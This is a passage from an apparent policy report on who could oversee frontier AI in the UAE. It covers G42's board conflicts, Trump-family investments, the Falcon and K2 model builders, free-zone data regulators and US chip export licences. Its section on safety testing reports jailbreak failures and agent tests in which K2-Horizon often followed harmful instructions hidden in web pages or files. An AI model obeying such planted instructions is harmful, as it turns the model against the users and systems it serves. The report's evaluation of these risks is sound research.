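These investments matter because OpenAI is also a partner in the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the emirate ordered OpenAI to halt a training run there, G42 could lose revenue as the host, and MGX's shares in OpenAI could fall in value. The four council members who sit on both boards would have two financial reasons to oppose the order, and Sheikh Tahnoun would be accountable for both companies. MGX's stake might give it some access to information about OpenAI's models, but a minority investor has no general right to inspect a training run and would normally have to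 keep what it learns confidential.

### The World Liberty Financial investment

The US government is the strongest outside check on G42, because the company needs American export licences for its chips. In 2026 the press reported a financial link between Sheikh Tahnoun and the family of President Trump, whose administration grants those licences.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 31 January 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoun's representatives had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. They made the agreement four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Bloomberg News' summary of the report, *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). Of the first $250 million, $187 million went to Trump family entities. At least $31 million was due to entities linked to the family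 of Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy.

World Liberty confirmed the transaction to Weiss (2026), whose article *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* reports that the two men who signed for the buyer hold top positions at G42. According to the Senate Democrats, Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. Separately, MGX used World Liberty's dollar-backed cryptocurrency in 2025 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, greatly increasing the amount of that currency in circulation.

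World Liberty's spokesperson called any link between the investment and the administration's decisions on chips "100% false" and objected to holding a private American company to a special standard. The White House said that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there are no conflicts of interest. G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss.

No published evidence shows that the United States made any policy decision in return for the investment. In their report, the Senate Democrats list ten American decisions after the investment that benefited the UAE, including permission in November 2025 for G42 to buy 35,000 advanced chips, and suggest that these decisions may have been a reward. The report is partisan, and timing alone cannot establish a motive. Saudi Arabia received permission for up to 35,000 of the same chips in the same month, which is at least as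 consistent with a general policy of selling to Gulf allies as with a favour to one investor.

Even without a bargain, the investment creates a conflict of interest. An American official who suspected G42 of breaking a licence condition would have to recommend penalties against a company whose chairman is a major investor in the president's family business. The official might do so, but would have reason to doubt that superiors would support the case.

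In August 2026, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) relayed another Wall Street Journal report, which said that Sheikh Tahnoun and co-investors hold 49% of the company through which World Liberty is seeking a bank charter. A federal banking regulator had given the proposed bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier. In late November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) described renewed scrutiny of the original deal and the chip approvals that followed it.

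### What it would take to halt a G42 project

If tests on a half-trained model at the campus showed that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and G42 and its tenant wanted to continue training it, the council would have to learn of the result before it could intervene. No published Emirati rule requires a developer or data centre owner to report such a result. Peng Xiao could tell the council at its next meeting, a more direct channel than most regulators have, but he would be informing on his own company and perhaps on its most important customer.

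To enforce its decision, the council would probably have to ask the ruler for a new law or a direct order, because its published mandate includes no power to stop a company. Either could come quickly, since Abu Dhabi has no elected legislature to consult. The emirate could also withdraw land permits or cut the power supply. The Emirates Nuclear Energy Company, an important source of electricity, was one of ADQ's holdings, and since January 2026 it has been under the crown prince's holding company rather than Sheikh Tahnoun.

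Deciding to halt a G42 project would be the hardest part. If the four G42 directors stepped aside, the crown prince would preside over the remaining seven members, one of whom, Al Suwaidi, works for a firm that Sheikh Tahnoun controls. The others are senior officials who owe their posts to the ruler. They would be unlikely to act against the President's brother without knowing what the President wanted, and Sheikh Tahnoun could appeal to the President directly. In practice, the council could halt a project only if Sheikh Tahnoun agreed or the President overruled him.

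The transfer of ADQ shows that the leadership can take a very large institution out of Sheikh Tahnoun's hands, although nobody has shown that the transfer was meant to restrain him. The government is also willing to change G42's plans for security reasons. After Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres, officials began to revise the plan for the campus. Four people told Reuters that it would probably become a network of sites across the UAE and that officials were considering putting some facilities underground, but G42 said that work was progressing as planned. These changes would protect G42's investment, whereas a halt on safety grounds would reduce its value. There is no public record of the council or the ruler imposing such a halt on G42.

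### The case for a single decision-maker

Some of what makes Sheikh Tahnoun a poor independent regulator could make him effective in an emergency. As national security adviser he should see intelligence about threats to the data centres, and as G42's chairman he can demand any document the company has. He could order a shutdown the same day without persuading a court. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives officials no power to stop a model.

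Sheikh Tahnoun may also take AI more seriously than most officials do. A foreign official told CSIS that he expects AI to be able to do any human job in the near future and sees this as a revolution in national security. This account is second-hand. If it is accurate, he would probably need little explanation of why a dangerous result mattered, but his belief could as easily lead him to race ahead as to be careful.

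G42's break with Chinese suppliers is the best evidence that Abu Dhabi's system can act quickly. The company sold its ByteDance shares and began to discard expensive equipment without a new law. The United States passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business, but ByteDance did not complete the deal until January 2026, when MGX took 15%. The comparison somewhat overstates Abu Dhabi's advantage, since selling a passive investment is much easier than forcing an unwilling foreign owner to sell a business.

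G42 also had a strong commercial reason to act, because Washington would not otherwise have let it buy the chips it wanted. Peng Xiao said at the time that the company could not work with both sides. The episode shows that Sheikh Tahnoun's companies can respond quickly when a foreign government threatens their growth. It is much weaker evidence that he would sacrifice growth over a danger that only his own staff had seen.

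A single decision-maker also depends on accurate information from subordinates. Managers who want a project to continue have an incentive to play down a worrying test, and a chairman who runs several institutions may never see the raw results. Separate inspectors would give him a second source, and he could keep the power to order an immediate halt. They would also give outsiders a reason to believe what G42 tells them. The company's announcement that it had left its Chinese investments was accurate but incomplete, and outsiders learned only months later, from a news report, that the investments had gone to another of Sheikh Tahnoun's firms.

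## The Advanced Technology Research Council as model builder and policy adviser

Abu Dhabi already employs people who could learn to inspect AI models. Many of them work for the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), whose research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), has been releasing its Falcon language models since 2023. ATRC's staff could help oversee other developers. But ATRC also owns companies that sell products based on its research, so it has its own interest in what the rules require, and its head advises the President.

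### Mandate, money and leadership

The then ruler of Abu Dhabi created ATRC with Law 14 of May 2020, published in full in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020). The law lists AI as one of many fields, alongside aerospace, food and construction. ATRC proposes research policy to the emirate's cabinet, the Executive Council. It also sets priorities, awards grants, runs programmes and can found companies. It supervises government-financed research, but the law gives it no power to license, inspect or fine a private developer. It could impose conditions on one only through a grant or contract.

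ATRC's money comes mainly from annual government appropriations and returns on its investments. Companies may also pay for specific research, and the law keeps this funding outside the approved budget. ATRC must report to the Executive Council every three months on its finances and progress, but the law does not require it to publish these reports.

ATRC works through three subsidiaries. TII does the research. ASPIRE manages research programmes and sets international competitions, according to the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a conference that ATRC has supported. VentureOne turns the results into companies. ATRC's profile for the STS forum, a science policy conference, lists AI71, QuantumGate, SteerAI and Nabat. AI71 matters most here because its products use the Falcon models. The newspaper Aletihad reported that Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed launched AI71 in 2023 to serve companies and countries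 that want to run AI on their own machines.

The crown prince has chaired ATRC's board since 2020 and now also chairs the Executive Council, the cabinet to which ATRC reports. He also takes part in commercial decisions. At a 2024 board meeting, he approved plans for three VentureOne businesses, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office.

The emirate's AI council, AIATC, sets AI policy and investment priorities, while ATRC funds and carries out research. The two councils have nearly the same leaders. The crown prince later restructured ATRC's board, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed issues resolution to restructure Advanced Technology Research Council* names its seven members. Six are also on The National's October 2025 list of AIATC members: the crown prince, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Sultan Al Jaber, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, Ahmed Al Kuttab and ATRC's secretary-general, Faisal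 Al Bannai. If AIATC asked ATRC for a second opinion on a G42 project, the advice would come from an organisation run largely by AIATC's members.

### What the Falcon models show

The table lists the main Falcon releases. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments developers train it on.

| Release | Parameters | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
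| Falcon 40B, May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, after a brief period with royalties |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text | TII's own, with limits on selling access to the model |
| Falcon 2, May 2024 | 11 billion | Over 5 trillion tokens | TII's own, with an acceptable-use policy |
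| Falcon 3, December 2024 | 1 to 10 billion | 14 trillion tokens for the 7-billion model | TII's own, with an acceptable-use policy |
| Falcon-H1, May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 billion | Up to 18 trillion tokens | TII's own |
| Falcon-H1R, January 2026 | 7 billion | Falcon-H1 7B plus 3.1 million worked examples | TII's own |

The models released before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Falcon 180B was one of the largest open models of its day. It scores 112 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, while Falcon 40B scores 104 and the current best model scores 167. Falcon 2 is more efficient, scoring 110 with a sixteenth of Falcon 180B's parameters. But Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B* ranks it 225th of 257 models, down from 33rd of 61 when it came out.

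TII has since concentrated on small models. When it launched Falcon-H1R, a TII researcher described efficiency, rather than scale, as a deliberate priority. *Falcon-H1R*, the model's technical report (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), gives scores of 88.1% and 83.1% on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model matched or beat several others two to seven times its size, a strong result for one that fits on a single graphics card. By September, a local rival of similar size, described below, had scored 93.0% and 90.7% on the same tests, although the two teams' methods may differ.

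TII announced the newest Falcon language model, Falcon-Emirati, on 6 October 2026. Aletihad reported that it has 7 billion parameters and is built to understand the Emirati dialect, including its idioms and cultural context. Foreign companies have little reason to serve this need well, and Falcon-Emirati does not compete with the leading general-purpose models.

TII's researchers have therefore trained a large model from scratch, designed an efficient architecture and used reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, which few government bodies have done. But training Falcon 180B took only about 4 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. California's law starts at 10^26, roughly 26 times as many. TII used 256 advanced Nvidia chips for one stage of Falcon-H1R's training, while a campus on Abu Dhabi's planned scale could hold hundreds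 of thousands. The researchers would understand how a frontier model works, but their work on Falcon has given them no experience of training or testing one.

### TII's safety tests

TII released Falcon 40B and 180B with a general warning that the models would repeat stereotypes common on the web. It advised anyone putting them into a product to add guardrails, which left most of the safety work to the user.

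By 2026 TII was publishing test results. Chaabane and colleagues gave Falcon-H1R 81,970 prompts from public safety benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, a classifier made by Meta, to judge the model's final answers separately from the reasoning it writes out beforehand. The classifier passed 98.19% of the answers but only 92.60% of the reasoning, flagging about 1,500 answers and 6,000 pieces of reasoning. The worst result for answers was five failures out of 50 on a set of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into dropping its refusals.

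Chaabane and colleagues see the gap as harmless, because a model has to think about a dangerous request to refuse it. They suggest organisations might show users only the final answers. That would work for a chatbot on a company's website, but Falcon-H1R is free to download, and anyone who runs it can read everything it writes.

Their safety evaluation did not cover whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, how it behaves when it can use tools, or how easily a user could remove its refusals with further training. The first omission probably matters little for a 7-billion-parameter model, since stronger models are free to download. It matters more because TII has yet to show that it can run dangerous-capability tests, although it signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety in 2024. A frontier AI inspector would spend much of its time on such tests.

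### MBZUAI and the K2 models

Abu Dhabi also funds a second model builder, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the emirate founded by law in 2019. MBZUAI released six K2-Horizon models on 3 September 2026. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. MBZUAI provides the K2 weights under Apache 2.0, along with the training data, the code and 380 intermediate versions of the models, while TII provides the Falcon weights under its own licence.

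K2-Horizon is also closer to the frontier than any Falcon model. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest model came first or second on most agentic and coding tests against four other open-weight models released around the same time. The model also beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one tool-use test. Its main weakness was expert-level scientific reasoning. Other developers are already building on the release. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report for a family of Arabic models, describes building each one from a finished K2-Horizon model.

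Even so, by the same rule of thumb, training the largest model took about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, counting only the parameters it uses for each token. The 32-billion-parameter version, which uses all its parameters for every token, took nearly twice as many. Both totals are well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Neither of Abu Dhabi's state-funded model builders therefore appears to have trained anything that American or European frontier rules would cover based on computing power alone.

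MBZUAI's safety testing is the best public evidence that people in the UAE can evaluate advanced models. The K2 Team gave the largest model control of a browser, files and code in a sealed environment and set it 311 tasks, 254 of them malicious. The model refused 46.9% of the malicious tasks outright and gave no usable help in 58.3%, compared with 71.6% for GLM-5.2, the safest of the three Chinese models in the comparison. It did worst on the 40 tasks in which the researchers hid harmful instructions in a web page or file it had to read. It refused only one of these outright and gave the attacker usable help in 25.

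The team concluded that the results do not support letting any of the six models act unattended or with broad authority. It blamed "shallow safety", meaning that the models recognise dangerous words better than dangerous actions. By publishing this finding about its own product, the developer showed some of the candour an inspector needs. The finding is also useful to the federal government as it introduces its own agents.

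The team used a fixed set of known attacks and tried each one only once, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. It did not test for deception or for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Like TII, the team relied on an American model to judge the answers, which a national testing body might not want to do with sensitive material.

In tests of risks specific to the UAE, the largest K2-Horizon model refused 99.5% of harmful requests about Emirati institutions and people, including critical infrastructure, government bodies and members of the royal families. Refusing to help attack a power station is uncontroversial, but refusing a request about a ruler could prevent either harassment or criticism, and the overall score does not distinguish between them. The model also declined to answer 12% of a separate set of leading questions about the UAE. A state testing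 body would need to separate political sensitivity from physical danger, or foreign developers would have reason to distrust its results.

### ATRC's voice in policy

Al Bannai is ATRC's most direct link to the leadership. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* noted in January 2024 that he also chaired the emirate's defence technology group. Official announcements have since called him the President's adviser on strategic research and advanced technology. He can therefore influence a frontier AI rule as the President's adviser, as a member of AIATC and as the head of ATRC.

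Under the 2020 law, ATRC's secretary-general proposes legislation and regulations related to the council's work, and the board approves them and sends them to the Executive Council. ATRC could use this route to propose safety conditions for government-funded AI research, but a rule for private data centres would be harder to fit within its remit.

ATRC presents itself abroad as both a laboratory and a leader on the governance of new technology. It lists the first Governance of Emerging Technologies Summit among its achievements and says the event put responsible innovation at the centre of the agenda. At Davos in January 2026, TII and the World Economic Forum announced an Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies. According to Dubai Media Office, the cabinet affairs minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, and Sheikha Latifa bint Mohammed, a daughter of Dubai's ruler, attended the signing. Summits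 and partnerships can spread good practice, but they do not bind developers.

ATRC clearly supports the open release of AI models. In February 2024 it pledged $300 million to a foundation for promoting open-source generative AI. When TII released Falcon-H1R in January 2026, a TII researcher said the open release reflected a commitment to accessibility and collaboration. These arguments concern who benefits from AI and do not address the main objection to open release, which is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

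MBZUAI has addressed regulators more directly. Its president, Eric Xing, told Reuters on 3 September 2026 that K2-Horizon was meant to show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive" (via The Express Tribune).

Openness benefits safety because outside researchers can check the K2 Team's claims, study how dangerous behaviour develops during training and look for problems in the data. But openness also makes safeguards easier to avoid, because anyone can start from a version of the model saved before the developers finished training it to refuse. The benefits probably outweigh the added danger at K2-Horizon's level of capability, since comparable models are already available, but that could change if either institution released a much more capable model.

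### Could ATRC's researchers test other developers' models?

ATRC's interests conflict with some oversight rules more than others. A requirement to obtain approval before publishing any model's weights would slow every Falcon release and could hurt AI71. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations would not affect Falcon and would apply mainly to G42's tenants. ATRC could therefore support strict rules for the largest developers with little harm to its own interests, although the board members who also sit on AIATC might view such rules differently.

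Lending researchers to a separate testing body would reduce the conflict further, and Abu Dhabi's public service already has rules for secondments. A pension law published in the same gazette issue as ATRC's founding law specifies who pays contributions for seconded employees. However, there is no body to receive the researchers. ATRC's founding law does not create one, and the federal AI and Data Authority has no known testing team.

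Foreign developers would probably object first. OpenAI might hesitate to give unreleased models to researchers who will later return to a rival laboratory, especially one whose board overlaps with the council that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. Given Falcon's modest position, TII is hardly a commercial threat to OpenAI, but confidential training methods would still be valuable to it. The testing body would need to pay the researchers itself, keep them for several years and then bar them for a time from working on competing models. It would also need the right to report a dangerous result without first asking ATRC's board.

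MBZUAI may be the better place to start recruiting, because its team has already built and published tests for AI agents. It is not independent of the same leadership either, since Jassem Al Zaabi, a director of G42 and MGX, was an adviser to the university in January 2024. But a small team from both institutions could first gain experience by testing the agents that federal ministries are buying, before any law gave it power over a private training run.

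## The Dubai and Abu Dhabi financial free zones as separate regulators

The data protection commissioners of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are two technology regulators that already inspect private companies, demand information from them and fine them. Neither belongs to the UAE's federal government. DIFC and ADGM are business districts with their own company law, courts and financial supervisors, and DIFC also has the country's most detailed binding rules on AI. A foreign developer could easily choose one of these zones as the legal home of its Gulf business, so it matters what their regulators could require of it.

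### How a zone replaces federal law

The UAE's *Federal Law No. 8 of 2004 Concerning Financial Free Zones* (2004) is the legal basis for the zones. A federal decree creates each zone, and the Cabinet sets its location and area. Article 3 makes the zones subject to all federal laws "with the exception of federal civil and commercial laws", so federal rules on contracts, companies and insolvency do not apply there. Article 7 allows the emirate to pass its own laws in their place, within the limits of the zone's purpose. Federal criminal law still applies, including the laws on money laundering and cybercrime, so hacking a bank from a DIFC office is the same offence as hacking it from elsewhere in Dubai.

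The free zones were meant to attract foreign finance, and they gave foreign institutions a legal system they recognised. Zone companies could not take deposits from the domestic market or deal in the local currency, which protected Emirati banks. DIFC's chief executive welcomed the law within weeks, according to Al Bawaba's *DIFC welcomes federal Financial Free Zone Law* (2004).

Both zones' courts work in English and follow the common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions, while courts in the rest of the country work mainly in Arabic and apply civil codes. ADGM applies English common law directly, while DIFC has written its own statutes and uses common law to fill the gaps. Many of the zones' judges previously sat in senior courts in England and other Commonwealth countries. DIFC's *Laws and Regulations* describes its courts as an independent system for civil and commercial matters;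 the ordinary courts still handle prosecutions.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates financial services in DIFC, and the Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA) does so in ADGM. Each zone's data commissioner covers a wider range of companies, since almost every business holds personal data.

The zones' exemption from federal commercial law would complicate a federal AI law. If the government based the AI law on its power over commercial law, a developer might avoid it by incorporating in a zone. A law based on security or criminal law would apply in the zones, and drafters could also name the zones explicitly, as the federal media law does. The UAE PDPL, by contrast, exempts companies in zones that have their own data protection rules. Article 7 of the 2004 law lets federal officials inspect a zone, but only to check its compliance with that law, and they report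 to the Cabinet.

### DIFC's Regulation 10

Regulation 10 took effect on 1 September 2023 and was among the first legal provisions in the UAE to mention AI, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). It supplements DIFC's data protection law. The regulation covers any machine-based "system" that operates with some autonomy, processes personal data and produces output from it, according to the text in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023). A bank's chatbot would normally qualify, as would a frontier model that answers questions about named people.

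A **deployer** is the person or company that has authority over the system or benefits from it, even if someone else hosts it and decides what it does. DIFC treats the deployer as the data controller, the party with the main legal responsibility. An **operator** runs or supervises the system on the deployer's behalf and counts as a data processor. If a wealth manager hires a software company to run an AI adviser for its clients, the wealth manager is the deployer and the software company is the operator. A company that builds a system for its own use is also a deployer, according to Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*.

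When someone first uses an application or website that relies on such a system, the deployer or operator must give them a clear notice. It must explain what the system does with personal data without human direction, what it produces, what safeguards it has and which standards its designers followed. If the system can set new purposes for itself, the notice must also describe the principles and limits people have imposed on it.

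Deployers and operators must also keep evidence and provide it on request. For example, they must show how the system brings in a human when its processing could discriminate against someone, and provide an assessment of that risk. A register must list the system's uses, whether it makes decisions alone, and who receives the data and where. Companies can redact trade secrets from the evidence they give customers, but the Commissioner can demand the full version. A frontier AI regulator would need the same power, because a developer's most important test results are often confidential.

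Anyone who uses or offers a system commercially must also limit its processing of personal data to purposes that people have defined or approved, or that the system has set for itself within human-defined constraints. This is the closest any published Emirati rule comes to addressing the concern that an AI system might pursue aims nobody gave it. But the rule covers only the purposes for which a system uses personal data, so a model that broke into a power station without using such data would not violate it.

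The strictest provisions cover high-risk processing, broadly meaning new technology that materially increases the risk to people's security or rights. Regulation 10 bans commercial systems from doing this unless four conditions hold:

- The Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements.
- The system meets them.
- It processes data only for purposes that people have defined or approved.
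- The deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose status and tasks resemble those of a data protection officer.

It is unclear whether the first condition has been met. Waystone reports that DIFC has published a certification framework, under which approved bodies will issue certificates. But *AI Regulation In The DIFC* (Taha, 2026), written in January, states that the Commissioner was still expected to set the requirements that year. Both may be right if DIFC published a general framework and left the detailed requirements for later. Read literally, the regulation forbids commercial high-risk processing until the requirements exist, though there is no sign that DIFC has enforced such a ban.

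Enforcement began much later than the regulation itself. Waystone reported that DIFC planned to start enforcing it early in 2026, and Noqta (2026), a technology vendor's blog, gives the date as 1 January. The blog is a weak source, but its date fits DIFC's plan and would have given companies 28 months to prepare.

In June 2026 DIFC proposed amendments to the regulation, which appear to be still in draft as of early December. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) explains that they would add safety to the design principles, including the risk of physical harm, and require Autonomous Systems Officers to have more technical expertise. The Commissioner could also recognise outside certification schemes. Where no suitable standard exists for a system, the Commissioner could convene a body to review and audit it, which could bring in specialists whom the Commissioner's office does not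 employ. The regulation would still apply only to systems that process personal data.

### ADGM's rules and the financial regulators

ADGM does not appear to have an equivalent of Regulation 10. Its Data Protection Regulations 2021 follow the European model and apply to AI as they do to any other use of personal data. Developers need a lawful basis for training on personal data and must assess high-risk processing in advance. People have rights over fully automated decisions about them. Companies must notify the zone's Office of Data Protection when personal data is lost or exposed, as ADGM's *Data Breach Notifications* sets out.

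The ADGM commissioner can demand information, direct a company to change its practices and fine it up to $28 million, but would have to connect any order to personal data. For instance, the theft of a model's weights would be a reportable breach only if it exposed personal data, and regulators elsewhere are still debating the technical question of whether it would.

The financial regulators have so far relied on guidance and research. In 2021, the DFSA and FSRA published guidelines with the central bank and the federal securities regulator for financial institutions on new technologies, including AI. The guidelines recommend good practice, and a DIFC company can cite them in its Regulation 10 notices.

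In late 2026 the DFSA published *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper on what advanced models mean for banks' cybersecurity. It explains, for example, that a bank may buy from several suppliers without realising that they all depend on the same model or infrastructure. It also examines how a bank can control agents that act on its behalf and restore trustworthy records after an attack. The paper carries a notice that it is not regulatory guidance or DFSA policy and creates no supervisory requirements.

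Even so, the paper shows that a UAE regulator is studying frontier AI as a source of danger as well as growth. The topic is becoming more pressing for the DFSA because the share of DIFC firms using AI rose from 33% in 2024 to 52%, according to *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026), an ANI news report. However, the DFSA supervises financial firms, so it could ask a bank how it controls a model but would have much less power over the company that trained the model.

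### Inspections, decisions and fines

DIFC's data commissioner is busy, mostly with routine compliance. DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* gives these figures:

| Activity | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Not given | Not given | 331 | Not given |
| Thematic assessments | Not given | Not given | 310 | Not given |
| Decisions after an investigation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
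| Final notices of administrative fines | Not given | 173 | 64 | Not given |

DIFC had about 6,900 active companies at the end of 2024, so the inspections reached roughly one in twenty. An automated process on the zone's client portal handles much of the inspection work, which suggests that many inspections resemble a questionnaire more than a visit. The fines are for basic failures, such as not renewing a registration or ignoring a request during an investigation. DIFC does not routinely publish details of the fines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024). None of the four investigation decisions is known to concern AI, and all predate the enforcement of Regulation 10.

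ADGM appears to have published only one data protection fine, but it gave its reasons in full. According to ADGM's *Penalty Notice Issued Under Section 55(1)* (2024), an employee of the health technology start-up Okadoc asked for her personal data in November 2022, after the company had given her notice. Okadoc missed the two-month deadline and later failed to answer the Office of Data Protection's follow-up questions. In May 2024 the commissioner fined it $20,000, or $16,000 if it paid early, out of a possible $28 million.

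The case is good evidence of how the office works, although it did not involve AI. After the employee settled with Okadoc and withdrew her complaint, the office continued its investigation to establish whether the company had broken the rules. It considered Okadoc's arguments one by one, and the company could ask the ADGM courts to review the decision. The office fined Okadoc even though the company had set up in ADGM as a condition of start-up funding from the Abu Dhabi Investment Office, a government body.

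The office was also slow. It took five months to get a proper reply to its questions and another nine to impose the fine, and a frontier training run could start and finish in those 14 months.

### A developer in ADGM with chips outside it

A frontier developer could plausibly incorporate in ADGM and train its model in a data centre in the desert outside Abu Dhabi, since Presight, G42's listed data analytics company, is already an ADGM company. The table shows what would bind the developer and its data centre under Emirati law.

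| Duty or power | What it follows | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration, accounts and directors' duties | The company | ADGM's registrar and courts |
| Lawful use of personal data, breach reports and cooperation with the commissioner | The company | ADGM's Office of Data Protection |
| Land, building permits and power supply | The place | Abu Dhabi's government and utilities |
| Network connections | The place | The federal telecoms regulator |
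| Criminal law | Both | Police, prosecutors and the ordinary courts |
| Reporting a very large training run | Neither | Nobody |
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Neither | Nobody |
| Halting a run because the model is dangerous | Neither | Nobody, short of a special order from the rulers |

The developer would probably rent the chips. Article 4 of the 2004 law requires zone companies to keep their physical presence inside the zone, and *Cabinet Resolution of 2007 Regarding the Executive Regulations of Federal Law* (2007) separately covers those that want to work outside it. The developer would therefore usually need another licence or a local subsidiary to run its own data centre outside the zone. If it rented from Khazna instead, it would control the model while Khazna controlled the building. ADGM's commissioner could question the developer about its training data but would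 have no general right to enter the data centre.

If the developer sold the model to a DIFC bank, DIFC's data law could apply to the developer. DIFC clarified in July 2025 that the law covers outside vendors that process personal data in the zone under a stable arrangement, according to Hadef & Partners' *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law*. Regulation 10 might then require notices and a register, but only after the model was finished and on sale.

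Data protection law could still give the free zones more power over frontier AI developers than it appears to. These developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which almost always includes personal data. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used its powers under EU law to restrict ChatGPT, and OpenAI took the service offline there for about four weeks. ADGM's data protection commissioner formally has similar powers and could try to impose a similar restriction.

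However, the Italian case shows why data protection law is a poor substitute for a safety law. OpenAI restored the service after it improved its privacy notices, let people object to the use of their data and added age checks, none of which changed what the model could do. A developer in ADGM could likewise satisfy the commissioner by removing personal data from its training set, and the resulting model might be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Regulation 10 has the same problem, because a small system that ranks job applicants can trigger its strictest provisions, while a far more capable model trained on code and scientific data with the names removed might not.

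### Are the zones' regulators independent?

The zones are the best evidence that the UAE can host regulators with real autonomy. They have complete statutes, consult the public on changes and let companies challenge decisions before experienced judges. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* reports that the July 2025 amendments also gave people the right to sue over misuse of their data. Enforcement in DIFC therefore no longer depends entirely on the Commissioner. The DFSA has also penalised prominent companies. In 2019 it fined two members of the Abraaj Group, once the Middle East's largest private equity firm, about $315 million in total for misleading investors and other offences.

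Abraaj had already collapsed and Okadoc was a start-up, so neither case showed whether a zone regulator would act against a company that the rulers still relied on. A frontier AI regulator in Abu Dhabi would face that decision almost immediately, because its first inspection would probably involve G42.

The regulators are also close to the bodies that promote the zones. DIFC's president appoints the data commissioner after consulting the board of the DIFC Authority, which runs the zone and recruits companies to it. Gulf News' *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks* quoted Jacques Visser as the commissioner in 2023, and its *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* quoted him as the Authority's chief legal officer in 2026. He may not have held both posts at once, but the regulator and the promoter evidently draw on the same small group of people.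 ADGM calls its data protection office independent, but the reference number on the Okadoc notice suggests that the office is part of the Registration Authority, which registers companies.

DIFC's data law treats state bodies more leniently. It exempts law enforcement work, and it exempts the zone's own institutions from some provisions where applying them would seriously interfere with the institutions' functions, according to Linklaters' *Data Protected*. Similar exceptions are common elsewhere, but they would matter more in an AI law because the state or its companies own much of what a regulator would need to inspect.

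The rulers can change the arrangement. DIFC's *Law on the Application of Civil and Commercial Laws* (2004) names the Ruler of Dubai as the lawmaker. In September 2021 the ruler issued a decree abolishing the institute behind DIFC's arbitration centre and moving its work to another body, which surprised many of the lawyers who used the centre. The federal Cabinet can also redraw the zones' boundaries. In 2023 it extended ADGM to a neighbouring island, making the zone about ten times larger. In principle, the Cabinet could use the same power to bring a data centre into a zone and take it out of federal commercial law.

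The rulers have mostly left the zones' courts and regulators alone because banks and investors came for predictable rules and could take their business to London or Singapore if judges started to favour local companies. Frontier AI would not create the same pressure. Developers want their contracts and secrets protected, but few would leave if the government failed to inspect their models. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may live in other countries and have no business in the UAE to withdraw. The UAE's nuclear regulator is therefore a closer precedent for safety supervision than the zones are.

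The zones could make foreign developers less reluctant to show unreleased models to Abu Dhabi's researchers. If Abu Dhabi set up a testing body under ADGM law, a developer could sign a confidentiality agreement with it that the zone's courts would enforce. The body would still need a separate law to make developers take part. It would also need staff who know how to test a frontier model, and neither zone's data commissioner has shown any sign of employing such people.

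## United States export licences as the working rules for Gulf data centres

The most detailed rules for Gulf data centres come from US export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips. When it licenses a sale, it can specify who may use the chips, how the owner must protect them and what the owner must report. A company that breaks these conditions could lose access to the next generation of chips, which would hurt it more than most fines.

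Most of the known conditions are meant to keep the chips away from China. In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for G42's chips, at least until April 2027, so it is unclear how many of the conditions apply to what the company buys now.

### The Microsoft-G42 agreement

G42's agreement with Washington predates its licences. In 2023 the company reached an understanding with BIS that it would cut back its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). In April 2024 Microsoft announced its investment in G42, along with a binding contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

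Despite its name, the agreement is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) says they developed the contract in close consultation with both governments. It covers security, export controls, business integrity and "responsible AI".

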